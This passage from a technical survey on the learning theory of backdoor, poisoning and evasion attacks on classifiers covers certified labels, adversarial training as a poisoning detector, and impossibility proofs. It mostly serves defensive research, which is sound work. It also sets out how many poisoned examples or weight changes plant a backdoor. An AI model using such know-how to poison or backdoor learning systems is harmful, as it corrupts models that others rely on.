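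For rules on a line, complexity can be the number of times the label changes as the score increases. In the example with 20 messages, let H now contain every function. A rule with one label change fits the data and labels 5.5 "not spam". With b between 0 and 4, labelling it "spam" takes at least three label changes, because the rule must switch to "spam" near 5.5, back to "not spam", and then to "spam" above 10. The learner therefore outputs "not spam" with c_low = 1 and c_high = 3. At b = 5, a single cut-off just below 5.5 labels it "spam" with five mistakes, so both labels have complexity 1 and the learner abstains. The user has to decide whether a true rule with three label changes is plausible, and the training set alone is not enough to determine this.

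Blum and Saless show that if the true rule changes label c times, and the changes are not too close together, then about (b + 1)c/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to certify all but a fraction ε of inputs. For large b, the uncertified fraction is about cη, similar to the rate dη.

Complexity can also depend on the test input. Blum and Saless use 1/d, where d is the distance from the test input x to the nearest point that the rule labels differently. For the simplest rule that gives x the label y and makes at most b mistakes, d is the distance from x to the (b + 1)th nearest training example with a label other than y. With b = 1 and x = 5.5, d is 6.5 for "not spam" and 0.5 for "spam". The label "not spam" is therefore correct if at most one example is poisoned and the true boundary is more than 0.5 away from x. This calculation needs no retraining, but other complexity measures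 can require much more computation. For a measure based on the smallest distance from the boundary to any training or test point, Blum and Saless give an efficient method for two labels and prove that the problem is NP-hard for three or more.

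## How backdoor robustness relates to evasion robustness

### One learner, many classifiers

Backdoor robustness at a test example (x, y) requires L(S')(x') = y for every allowed pair (S', x'). For each fixed S', this is evasion robustness of L(S') at x, so backdoor robustness means that every classifier the adversary can make L return is evasion-robust at x.

This equivalence relies on all the classifiers agreeing on y. If a definition only requires unchanged predictions, it must require this agreement separately. For example, every classifier that the majority learner returns gives one label to all inputs, so changing the test input never changes the prediction, but 11 relabellings can switch the learner from A everywhere to B everywhere. Under such a definition, backdoor robustness at x means that each L(S') gives a single label throughout B_r(x) and that L(S')(x) = L(S)(x) for every S'.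 The second requirement is robustness to instance-targeted poisoning.

Backdoor robustness therefore implies that L(S) is evasion robust, but the converse fails, as in the nearest-neighbour example. The same relation holds for averages over D. Let Evasion(h) be the corrupted-input risk of a classifier h. The hybrid risk is the largest value of Evasion(L(S')) over all S' in A_b(S), so it is at least Evasion(L(S)).

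This implication does not hold if the adversary must fix a simple trigger before training. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of input, and L returns the same classifier whatever its training set, so poisoning has no effect. This classifier errs on an input of kind i only if coordinate i changes. An evader who may change one coordinate can cause an error on every input, but a trigger that always changes the same coordinate causes errors on only 1 percent of inputs. The learner is therefore robust to fixed triggers of this type, although its classifier has an evasion risk of 100 percent.

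### Triggers inside and outside the radius

A user often has only a finished model L(S') and no way to know what the adversary changed. Evasion robustness of this one model still rules out some backdoors. If L(S') is evasion robust at x and the trigger moves x by at most r, then patch(x) lies in B_r(x), so the model labels it correctly. For a trigger that stays within distance r on every input, this gives

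attack success rate ≤ Evasion(L(S')) / Pr[f(x) ≠ t],

where t is the adversary's target label. With ten equally common labels, the denominator is 0.9. An evasion risk of 9 percent therefore limits the attack success rate to 10 percent, but an evasion risk of 50 percent only limits it to 56 percent.

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) repairs backdoored networks starting from a similar bound, and reports a significant gap between the two risks. Many adversarial examples (altered inputs that cause errors) are unrelated to the trigger. Training the network to resist all of them significantly reduced accuracy, so the method focuses on those shared by the backdoored and repaired networks.

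The bound does not cover triggers that move x by more than r. For photographs, a common l-infinity radius is 8/255, which is far too small to include a white square on a dark background. A model that looks evasion robust at that radius may therefore still contain a backdoor.

### Small triggers and random noise

A trigger shorter than r cannot work at an input where the model is evasion robust, but it can work in a model that only withstands random noise. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, consider attackers who want their trigger to survive perturbations such as image compression. These attackers want triggered inputs to still receive the label t, and clean inputs their correct labels, after most perturbations of size at most ε. Let η be the share of perturbations that may break either condition.

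If η were zero, the two conditions would contradict each other for any trigger no longer than ε, because the clean and triggered inputs are each an allowed perturbation of the other. Abad and colleagues point out that the contradiction disappears when η is positive and inputs have many coordinates. On a line, the intervals of radius ε around two points a distance ε apart share half their length. Any label the model gives a point in the shared half is wrong for at least one of the intervals, so η must be at least 1/4. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 coordinates, and in that many dimensions two Euclidean balls of radius ε with centers ε apart share almost none of their volume. Both conditions can then hold for a tiny η, although the model is not evasion robust.

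Removing one trigger does not make such a model evasion robust either. Abad and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, using a white 3 × 3 pixel square as the trigger, then applied a published repair method that reduced the square's success rate to 8.92 percent. Other alterations, found by a separate search for each image, still produced the target label 63.38 percent of the time. After another repair method, the success rates were 11.73 percent for the square and 80.88 percent for the other alterations.

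These alternative triggers may not all use the original backdoor, because ordinary networks have adversarial examples too. Before any repair, a standard search that aimed only for the target label succeeded on 98.18 percent of images with changes of at most 8/255. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that success alone does not show how an alteration works, so they guide their own search along the direction in which the original trigger shifts the network's internal features.

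### Turning adversarial examples into changed weights

Under the data-poisoning definition, a learner fails at x if its clean classifier has an adversarial example there, because the adversary can succeed without changing S. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved a less obvious connection for an adversary who changes the model's weights. Their setting is federated learning, in which many users train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. A malicious user can send the server any weights.

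The theorem applies to a fully connected network with ReLU activations, where each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its weight matrices have norm at most 1. Let E be a finite set of inputs that the adversary wants to mislabel, and let G be a finite set of ordinary examples that the network must continue to label correctly. There are two further conditions:

- For every input in E, some alteration shorter than ε makes the original network output the adversary's label.
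- At some layer, the activation vectors of all the inputs in E and G are linearly independent.

The adversary can then change the weights of that layer alone so that the network gives the chosen labels to the unaltered inputs in E and still labels those in G correctly. If |E| is the number of inputs in E, the change in the weights has norm at most

ε√|E| / ρ,

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activation vectors. It is close to zero when those vectors are almost linearly dependent. With ε = 0.1, 25 inputs in E and ρ = 2, the bound is 0.25.

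The proof chooses new weights that map the activations of each unaltered input x in E to the signal that the old weights produced for its adversarial example. For every input in G, the new weights must produce the same signal as before. These requirements are linear equations in the weight change. Linear independence guarantees that they have a solution, and the bound holds for the smallest one.

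The theorem applies only to small sets because it requires linearly independent activation vectors, and a layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 of them. It also does not cover inputs outside E and G. A companion lower bound shows that the required change is large when an input in E has nearly the same activations as one in G. Wang and colleagues use this to justify attacking unusual inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which they labelled "truck".

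The theorem gives weights that achieve this, but not a training set S' in A_b(S) from which L would learn them, so it does not show that an adversary can do this by changing data. Wang and colleagues also ran attacks in which malicious users changed only their own training data. Some of these got past standard defences, but the theorem does not explain why. Their conclusion that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples therefore applies to attacks that change the weights, under the conditions above.

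### Adversarial training as a test for poisoned data

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier evasion robust. The learner looks for a classifier with a small robust loss, which is the share of training examples (x, y) for which some allowed alteration of x receives a label other than y. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, this procedure either produces a backdoor-robust classifier or reveals that someone has corrupted the data.

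In their linear setting, the true label depends only on the first of two coordinates, and the trigger adds 100 to the second. Clean spam examples are at (1, 0) and clean "not spam" examples are at (−1, 0). The adversary adds copies of (1, 100) labeled "not spam" to the training set. A linear classifier with weights (1, −0.02) fits all of these examples, because it gives (1, 100) a score of 1 − 2 = −1. Ordinary empirical risk minimization can therefore return a backdoored classifier with zero training error.

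Adversarial training cannot fit both the honest spam and the planted examples. If its classifier labels (1, 100) "not spam", every honest spam message at (1, 0) counts as a failure, because adding the trigger would change its label. If it labels (1, 100) "spam", every planted example counts as a failure. With 9,500 honest examples, half of them spam, and 500 planted ones, the robust loss is therefore at least 5 percent. The true rule would have a robust loss of zero on the honest data alone.

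The learner can use this difference to decide whether to accept the data. Suppose it accepts a training set of 10,000 examples only if some classifier has a robust loss of at most 1 percent on it. That classifier fails on at most 100 examples. Even if all 100 are among the 9,500 honest ones, its robust loss on honest data is below 1.1 percent, and with enough honest examples, its evasion risk under D is close to that loss. The learner may miss a few planted examples, but the resulting classifier still resists the trigger.

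As in Problem 2, the learner knows the set F of possible triggers, which preserve true labels, and the true rule f belongs to H. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The learner can find the member of H with the lowest robust loss, which may take an infeasible amount of computation.
- The robust losses of the classifiers in H form a class of finite VC dimension. This class can have infinite VC dimension even when H does not.

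Knowing F is a strong assumption, because the set of triggers that preserve true labels depends on f, the rule the learner is trying to find. If F omits the adversary's trigger, the guarantee does not cover it. If F includes alterations that change true labels, even f has a positive robust loss, and the learner may reject honest data. Manoj and Blum suggest that the assumption is natural when f has a wide margin and the triggers are short shifts.

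They tested the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was an X in the top left corner that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, and the target label was 0. For adversarial training, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in small steps for a harmful alteration within an l-infinity ball. The ball's radius was 0.3, so it contained the trigger.

| Poisoned share of training set | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
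|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Robust loss on training data, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Robust loss on test data, adversarial training | 9% | 9% | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| Error on clean test data, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

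Adversarial training almost entirely defeated the backdoor, and its training loss rose with the share of poisoned data. Results for the other nine target labels were similar, with attack success between 3 and 6 percent at the highest level of poisoning. Ordinary training did not reveal the poisoning in this way, because its error on the training data stayed at 1 percent and its robust loss was 100 percent even without poison.

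The training loss is a less convincing sign of poisoning when only a little of the data is poisoned. It rose only from 9 to 13 percent when 5 percent of the data was poisoned, so the learner would need to know roughly what loss to expect from clean data. Such a small rise would be hard to interpret on harder images, where adversarial training leaves a high robust loss anyway. PGD may also miss some harmful alterations, so these figures are estimates rather than certificates.

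### Filtering and robust generalization

A learner that rejects its training set must still learn from the unpoisoned examples. Manoj and Blum compare two tasks. In backdoor filtering, the learner must remove enough poisoned examples that adversarial training on the rest gives a classifier with low evasion risk. In robust generalization, the learner can use any method to find such a classifier. They prove that an algorithm for either task can be turned into one for the other, again assuming that the learner knows F.

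To get from filtering to generalization, the learner filters the data and then applies adversarial training. The proof holds when at most a third of the training set is poisoned and the filter keeps nearly all the honest examples.

In the other direction, the learner splits the training set at random into two halves and runs the robust algorithm on each. It then checks each half with the classifier trained on the other and deletes every example whose label disagrees with the prediction. A robust classifier labels a triggered spam message "spam", so the planted label "not spam" disagrees with the prediction.

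Suppose 1,200 of 12,000 examples are poisoned, and both classifiers are wrong on 1 percent of honest examples and 1 percent of triggered ones. The procedure deletes about 1,188 poisoned examples and 108 honest ones. About 12 of the remaining 10,704 examples are poisoned, or roughly 0.1 percent, which adversarial training can tolerate. This direction allows at most a sixth of the training set to be poisoned, compared with a third in the other direction. Manoj and Blum attribute the difference to their method of proof.

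A robust learner does not have to delete any data. For instance, a vote among submodels keeps every example, but if the resulting classifier resists the triggers in F, most of the planted examples can be found by checking where it disagrees with the training labels. The equivalence also holds for efficient algorithms when the learner can minimize the robust loss efficiently, as it can for linear classifiers with suitable sets of shifts.

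### When adversarial training helps the attacker

Experiments with triggers outside the training ball have produced very different results. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) added small patches to 5 percent of the training images, all from the target class, and kept their correct labels. They then compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

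| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under evasion attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the networks more robust to evasion but also made the backdoors much easier to plant. Weng and colleagues found the same with a training method that certifies evasion robustness. On MNIST, it certified correct predictions for 84.1 percent of test images, but the attack success rate rose from 36.3 to 92.4 percent. Because the ten digits are roughly equally common, a trigger that stayed inside the certified ball could succeed on at most about 18 percent of images from outside the target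 class. The trigger must therefore have moved most images outside the ball, where the certificates did not apply.

Whether training loss reveals a backdoor also depends on how the planted images are labeled. In Manoj and Blum's experiment, the planted labels were false, so a robust classifier could not fit them. Fitting a correctly labeled planted image does not conflict with robustness, because the true rule gives the image that label with or without the patch. Such an image therefore need not raise the training loss, and the backdoor may go undetected.

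Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that small perturbations cannot erase. A bright patch is such a feature, and in the poisoned data it reliably predicts the target label. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), this describes the finding better than a general trade-off does, since it applies to triggers that agree with the labels of the images carrying them. The explanation may be incomplete, because adversarial training also raised the success rate of a subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a small region, from 33.5 to 72.4 percent on CIFAR-10.

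The outcome also depends on which alterations the learner trains against. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, planted a checkerboard patch in CIFAR-10 images without changing their labels. As they increased the l-infinity radius of the adversarial training to 12/255, attack success reached 100 percent, as the earlier results would suggest. At 16/255 it fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70 percent. Training against small shifts in pixel positions worked much better, with 3.03 percent attack success and 84.21 percent clean accuracy. Random shifts that reduced accuracy about as much left attack success at 44.98 percent.

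Training with position shifts worked poorly against an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image, but training with perturbations within an l-infinity radius of 4/255 reduced that attack's success rate from 98.47 to 4.56 percent. Gao, Wu and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of training. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered average attack success from 97.24 to 2.44 percent, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.41 to 81.60 percent. These results are empirical, since the defence also worked against triggers for which a norm ball of the training radius gives no guarantee.

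More recent test results still conflict. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) uses a trigger that is a kind of adversarial perturbation. In its tests on CIFAR-10 with three network designs, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under evasion attack but did not lower the backdoor's success rate.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, found that penalizing the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input x does weaken backdoors. The length of this gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as x moves. Adversarial training also discourages long gradients, because for a small radius r, the highest loss within distance r of x is approximately the loss at x plus r times the gradient's length.

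The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. If the adversary plants b nearly identical examples, they shift the score of a similar triggered input by roughly b/(b + c) of the largest possible shift. Here c grows with the strength of regularization, which limits how closely the model fits its data. Ten planted examples produce half of the largest shift when c = 10 and a tenth when c = 90. In linear regression, the gradient penalty has the same effect as increasing c. Small groups of unusual but clean examples lose influence in the same way, so the model also fits clean data less well.

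Granziol's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used triggered images with false labels. A stronger penalty reduced attack success but always lowered test accuracy. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images did not stop the attack by itself, but combined with the penalty it greatly increased the share of poisoned images the adversary needed.

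## An impossibility proof from deleting a few training examples

Hybrid attacks, which combine poisoning with later evasion, can make some learnable problems impossible to learn, however many examples the learner has. Diochnos and colleagues proved this in 2019 for a poisoner that only deletes training examples. The fraction η that it may delete can be as small as 1/n^10, where n is the input dimension. The evader moves each input by a distance that is small compared with the input's length. Under this attack, no learner can guarantee an adversarial risk of at most 90 percent with even 51 percent probability.

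### Two rules that differ on a rare region

Suppose the n coordinates of an input are independent standard normal numbers, and the true rule gives the label A on one side of a plane through the origin and B on the other. These half-spaces have a finite VC dimension, so they are PAC learnable when there is no attack. Two such rules agree on almost every input if their planes meet at a small angle. At an angle of 0.00036 degrees, they disagree on two inputs in a million, all in the thin wedges between the planes.

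The attack uses two rules of this kind, f_1 and f_2, which disagree on a region of probability p:

1. The poisoner deletes every training example that lies in this region.
2. The remaining examples have the same labels under both rules, so the learner sees the same data whichever rule is true.
3. The learner returns a classifier h. At each input in the region, the label that h gives is wrong under one of the two rules. The risks of h under f_1 and f_2 therefore add up to at least p, and one of them is at least p/2.
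4. The evader moves test inputs to places where h is wrong.

The rule that suffers in the third step can vary with the training set, but at least one of the two suffers on at least half of all training sets. The poisoner doesn't need to know which rule is true, because it deletes the same region in both cases.

With p = η, the poisoner deletes ηm examples on average, and sometimes more. A poisoner who may never delete more than ηm examples can choose a region with p = η/100 instead. By Markov's inequality, that region contains more than ηm examples in at most 1 percent of training sets, whatever their size. For one of the two rules, the attack still succeeds with probability at least 49.5 percent, which is enough for the theorem.

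If p is two in a million, deletion may force an ordinary risk of only one in a million, which is too small for any realistic test to detect. The fourth step turns this into an adversarial risk of 99 percent.

### Concentration of measure

If we toss 10,000 fair coins, the set W of outcomes with at most 5,000 heads has a probability of about one half. Since 99 percent of outcomes have at most 5,116 heads, nearly every outcome can be brought into W by turning over at most 116 coins, or about 1 percent of them. Few outcomes are far from W because the random variations in many coins mostly cancel out.

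Concentration of measure means that this is true of every set with a probability of at least one half. For a set W, let W_r contain all inputs within distance r of some member of W. The concentration function is

α(r) = the largest value of Pr[x not in W_r], over all sets W with Pr[x in W] ≥ 1/2.

A distribution is concentrated if α(r) is close to zero at a distance r that is small compared with the typical length of an input. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of distributions, one for each dimension n, for which

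α(r) ≤ k_1 · e^(−k_2 · r²/n)

with constants k_1 and k_2 that do not depend on n. Distances here are scaled so that a typical input has a length of about n. A few multiples of √n then make α(r) tiny, and √n is a shrinking share of n as the dimension grows. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many examples, including normally distributed vectors, uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and strings of independent symbols with distance measured by the number of symbols changed.

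The learner's error region is usually much smaller than one half, so the proof needs an expansion lemma for small sets. Let W be the error region, with probability ε. If α(r_1) < ε and α(r_2) ≤ γ, then

Pr[x within distance r_1 + r_2 of W] ≥ 1 − γ.

The proof first shows that more than half of all inputs are within r_1 of W. Suppose that at most half were. The other inputs would form a set V with probability at least one half, so by concentration more than 1 − ε of all inputs would be within r_1 of V. Since W has probability ε, at least one of them would be in W. But every input in V is further than r_1 from W, which is a contradiction. Applying concentration again, to the inputs within r_1 of W, shows that all but a fraction γ of inputs are within r_1 + r_2 of W.

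### A Gaussian example

For standard normal inputs, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the exact result. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state it as

Pr[W_r] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Pr[W]) + r),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Distance is Euclidean, and the two sides are equal when W is a half-space.

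In dimension 10,000, a typical input has length √10,000 = 100. If the learner errs on one input in a million, then 99 percent of inputs lie within about 4.75 + 2.33 ≈ 7.1 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region, because Φ⁻¹(0.000001) ≈ −4.75 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The evader therefore has to change such an input by at most about 7 percent of its length. In dimension one million, where a typical length is 1,000, the same distance is about 0.7 percent of the length.

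Making the error rarer gives little protection. When p falls by a factor of 100 under the strict budget above, the radius rises only from 7.1 to 7.9. Even if the poisoner may delete only a fraction 1/n^10 (10^−40 here), a radius of 15.7 is enough. The radius grows roughly in proportion to √ln(1/η).

Half-spaces are even more fragile than this bound suggests. If f_1 is true and the learner returns f_2, the wedges of error touch the true boundary everywhere, so every input is at least as close to an error as to the boundary. Since 99 percent of inputs are within 2.6 of the boundary, they are also within 2.6 of an error, however thin the wedges are.

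Diochnos and colleagues also extend the argument to show that, for half-spaces, the failure affects at least half of the possible true rules. They cover classifiers that choose labels at random too, though the adversarial risk that the attack can force then falls from 99 percent to a little over 49 percent.

### What deletion adds to evasion

The same argument applies to an evader without a poisoner when the training set is too small. If f_1 and f_2 disagree on a fraction 1/(100m) of inputs, m honest examples all miss those inputs with probability about 99 percent. The learner then cannot tell the rules apart and has risk at least 1/(200m) under one of them. The next table applies the Gaussian bound to this error in dimension 10,000.

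| Radius r | Share of typical length | Smallest error the evader can spread to 99% of inputs | Training set that is still too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 7.1% | 10^−6 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 8 × 10^−15 | 600 billion |
| 15 | 15% | 4 × 10^−37 | about 10^34 |
| 20 | 20% | 3 × 10^−70 | about 10^67 |

If the evader may move inputs by a fraction ρ of their typical length, the number of examples needed is at least 2^(cρ²n), where c is a constant and n is the dimension. This is exponential in n, whereas ordinary learning of half-spaces needs a number roughly proportional to n.

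Exponentially many examples can still be enough, however, if H is finite. Consider again the rules that output "yes" when every listed feature is present, with each of n features present half the time. Let f_1 list 19 features and let f_2 list the same 19 and one more. f_1 and f_2 disagree only when the first 19 are present and the twentieth is absent, which happens for about one input in a million. Ten million honest examples contain about ten such inputs, and the learner can tell from their labels which of the two rules is true. With enough data, the learner can rule out every false list, and a classifier that equals the true rule has zero error-region risk at every radius.

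A poisoner who may delete one training example in a million can remove those ten examples, or about 1,000 from a training set of a billion. The learner then has no evidence to tell the two lists apart. If it returns the wrong one, the evader can reach a misclassified input by setting 20 features, which takes ten changes on average. Deletion therefore stops the error region from shrinking as m grows. Without deletion, the evader depends on the training data lacking these examples, and a large enough training set will include them.

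This comparison depends on H being finite, as it is when a computer stores a half-space's weights with limited precision. If the weights are exact real numbers, Diochnos and colleagues note that evasion alone makes half-spaces unlearnable under the normal distribution. No finite training set removes all the error between the planes, so the impossibility result holds without deleting any examples.

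The impossibility proof also requires the deleted fraction to stay constant as m grows, although the fraction can be tiny. Any two different lists of features disagree on at least 2^−n of all inputs. If the poisoner can delete only √m examples, then once m exceeds 4^n they can no longer delete every example that distinguishes two lists, and learning becomes possible again. With 100 features, this takes about 10^60 examples.

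### Where the proof stops working

The proof works only if H contains rules that disagree on few inputs. Suppose instead that the inputs are random bits, and that each rule labels an input by whether a certain subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two such rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a poisoner would have to delete about half of the training set to hide the difference. A poisoner limited to 1 percent cannot do this, and the learner can identify the rule exactly.

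The theorem also needs error-region risk, which uses the true label of x', rather than corrupted-input risk, which uses the true label of x. In the Gaussian example with r = 7.1, the evader can push practically every input across the true boundary, so even the true rule has a corrupted-input risk of nearly 100 percent. Learning with low corrupted-input risk is then impossible even without poisoning, so we would learn nothing about deletion from a theorem that used it.

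The two risks would agree if a wide margin separated the classes, but the proof relies on a concentrated distribution, in which two large classes cannot be more than r apart. For example, if two classes each contain 49 percent of standard normal inputs, the isoperimetric inequality implies that they can be at most 0.05 apart, even in a space where a typical input has length 100.

Deleting training examples does limited harm when the data form well-separated clusters. Suppose one kind of message makes up a millionth of all mail and is more than r away from everything else. Deleting its training examples may cause errors on that kind of message, but the evader cannot move other messages into the cluster. Diochnos and colleagues left open whether a similar impossibility result holds for corrupted-input risk.

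A third limit, which matters for backdoors in particular, is that the proof lets the evader alter each input differently instead of adding one fixed trigger. In the half-space example, the wedges of error contain two inputs in a million, and the best fixed shift of length 7.1 moves only about 18 in a million into them. The theorem rules out robustness to hybrid attacks, and therefore to the stronger adversary who knows x when changing S, but not to a simple fixed trigger.

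### Are real images concentrated?

A photograph is not a vector of independent, normally distributed numbers. Zhao calls the corresponding theorem for inputs on a sphere a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classification is impossible. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to test real datasets for concentration. They fix the size of an error region and search for a region of that size with as few images as possible within distance r. If the distribution were concentrated at that distance, every such region would be close to most images.

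They searched among regions built from boxes or balls. Prescott and colleagues later searched among half-spaces and found regions with far fewer images nearby. In the table, r is the largest change allowed to each pixel or coordinate.

| Data | r | Size of error region | Inputs within r, boxes | Inputs within r, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated normal inputs, n = 784 | 1.0 | 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
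| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |

The exact answer for the simulated inputs is 26.0 percent, so the second method is much more accurate there. For photographs, it found an error region that covers about 5 percent of images and that an evader could reach from only 6.3 percent of them. Concentration therefore does not imply that a classifier with 5 percent error must be fragile at this radius. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) refines the estimates for CIFAR-10 by accounting for how much people disagree about the images' labels.

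These measurements remove a premise of the impossibility proof, but they show only that some error regions are hard to reach, not that image classifiers are safe from hybrid attacks. A poisoner chooses which examples to delete, and needs only one pair of plausible rules whose region of disagreement is close to many images. A real learner's errors may also be much easier to reach than the best region found in the search. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues found that in most settings, the best robustly trained models of the time had far higher robust error than concentration required.

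In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a classifier can have low corrupted-input risk at radius r only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−rn). They call such a class "concentrated", which is different from concentration of measure. A robust classifier does exist if every class occupies its own set and these sets are far enough apart. It assigns each class's label to everything within r of that class's set.

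Tests on larger images support the first condition but leave the second unsettled. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced the same photographs to several resolutions to vary the dimension without changing the subject. The estimated volume of each class shrank at least exponentially as the dimension grew, which made a standard impossibility bound vacuous. They could not check whether the classes were far enough apart.

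The networks nevertheless became easier to fool at higher resolutions. For a vegetable seed classifier built on CLIP features, the mean squared change per pixel needed for a 90 percent attack success rate fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Sharper bounds and faster attacks

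Diochnos and colleagues asked how far an evader must be able to move inputs before learning needs more than a polynomial number of examples. When the inputs are strings of n random bits, their bound requires an evader who can change slightly more than √n bits. Gourdeau found a much lower threshold, on the order of log n, for rules that check a list of features. The number of examples needed to learn these rules grows at least exponentially with the number of bits the evader may flip. A polynomial number of examples is enough when the number of flips is at most proportional to log n, but not when it grows faster than log n. If the learner must succeed under every distribution, an evader who can flip a single bit defeats it for every non-trivial class.

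*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary PAC learning, up to constant factors, for any choice of the sets B_r(x) and any distribution. Gourdeau's single-bit result rules out the same guarantee for error-region risk. The number of examples needed for robustness to evasion therefore depends heavily on which label counts as correct for x'.

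Concentration also lets the poisoner attack through the training set alone. A training set is a string of m independent examples, and the number of examples replaced is a distance between the original string and the new one. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this to show that if a deterministic learner errs on a given input with probability δ, a poisoner can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing √(m · ln(1/(δγ))) examples. With a million examples, about 3,000 correctly labelled replacements are enough to raise it from 1 percent to 99 percent. A learner can still withstand this many replacements, as partition and vote does, if its probability of error on that input is far smaller when the data are honest.

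These proofs show that a successful attack exists, but finding it might take too much computation. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives polynomial-time poisoning attacks that replace on the order of √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones and raise a constant probability of failure to nearly 1. The poisoner can choose each replacement without seeing later examples. The paper also gives polynomial-time evasion attacks for some natural input distributions, so limiting the adversary's computing power does not restore robustness in general.

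## Spare capacity in the hypothesis class and the cost of a backdoor

A backdoor attack usually adds examples to the training data, and the learner must fit them along with the clean ones. Whether it can depends on the hypothesis class H. If every rule in H that is right on ordinary mail is also right on marked mail, none of those rules can fit the planted examples. If H also contains a rule that is right on ordinary mail and wrong on marked mail, an adversary may be able to make the learner choose it. Manoj and Blum measure this spare capacity with a quantity called memorization capacity, and prove that it determines whether an attack can satisfy Problem 2, their definition of a successful backdoor attack with a fixed trigger.

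### Memorization capacity

Take a true rule f in H and a family of sets of inputs. H can memorize k sets on top of f if the family contains k nonempty sets X_1, ..., X_k, no two of which overlap, with the following property. For every choice of labels y_1, ..., y_k, some classifier h in H satisfies

h(x) = y_i for every x in X_i, and Pr[h(x) = f(x)] = 1 with x drawn from D.

The memorization capacity is the largest such k.

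Every set that H can memorize has probability zero under D. If one classifier labels X_1 as A, another labels it as B, and both agree with f with probability 1, then D produces an input in X_1 with probability zero, so Manoj and Blum call such sets irrelevant.

The true rule for the earlier filter is "spam if the score is greater than 0". Suppose that real spam has scores from 0.5 to 1 and honest mail has scores from −1 to −0.5. One trigger changes the score of every spam message to 0.3 and leaves honest mail unchanged. It preserves labels because the true label at 0.3 is "spam". Cut-offs of 0 and 0.4 both classify all real mail correctly, but only the cut-off of 0 labels 0.3 "spam". The capacity relative to this trigger is 1.

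Another trigger subtracts 0.3 from every score. It turns spam with a score of 0.9 into spam with a score of 0.6, a score that some unmarked spam already has. No threshold can label all the marked spam "not spam" and still classify real mail correctly, so the capacity relative to this trigger is zero. In general, the family contains one set for each allowed trigger. We form each set by applying its trigger to every input that D can produce whose true label differs from the target label t.

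Capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, because if H can memorize k sets, it can label k inputs, one from each set, in every possible way. Unlike the VC dimension, capacity also depends on D. Half-spaces through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d. Manoj and Blum show that their capacity is also d when D always produces the origin, because H can still label the d coordinate directions freely. When D covers a whole ball, the capacity of the same class is zero.

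### Why the number of planted examples matters

Manoj and Blum's first theorem concerns capacity of at least 1 relative to the allowed triggers. For some trigger, the adversary then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ by inserting a number of examples of order

b = (VC(H) + ln(1/δ)) / ε_adv,

where 1 − ε_adv is the desired attack success rate. The size of the honest training set does not appear in this formula.

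The proof uses standard learning theory. Because the capacity is at least 1, some h in H gives the label t to every marked input and agrees with f on ordinary ones. This h makes no mistakes on the honest and planted examples together, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) must return a classifier that also makes none, though perhaps not h itself. The planted examples are an independent sample of marked inputs, all with the label t. If there are enough of them, the PAC guarantee implies that any classifier in H that fits them all gives the label t to all but a fraction ε_adv of marked inputs.

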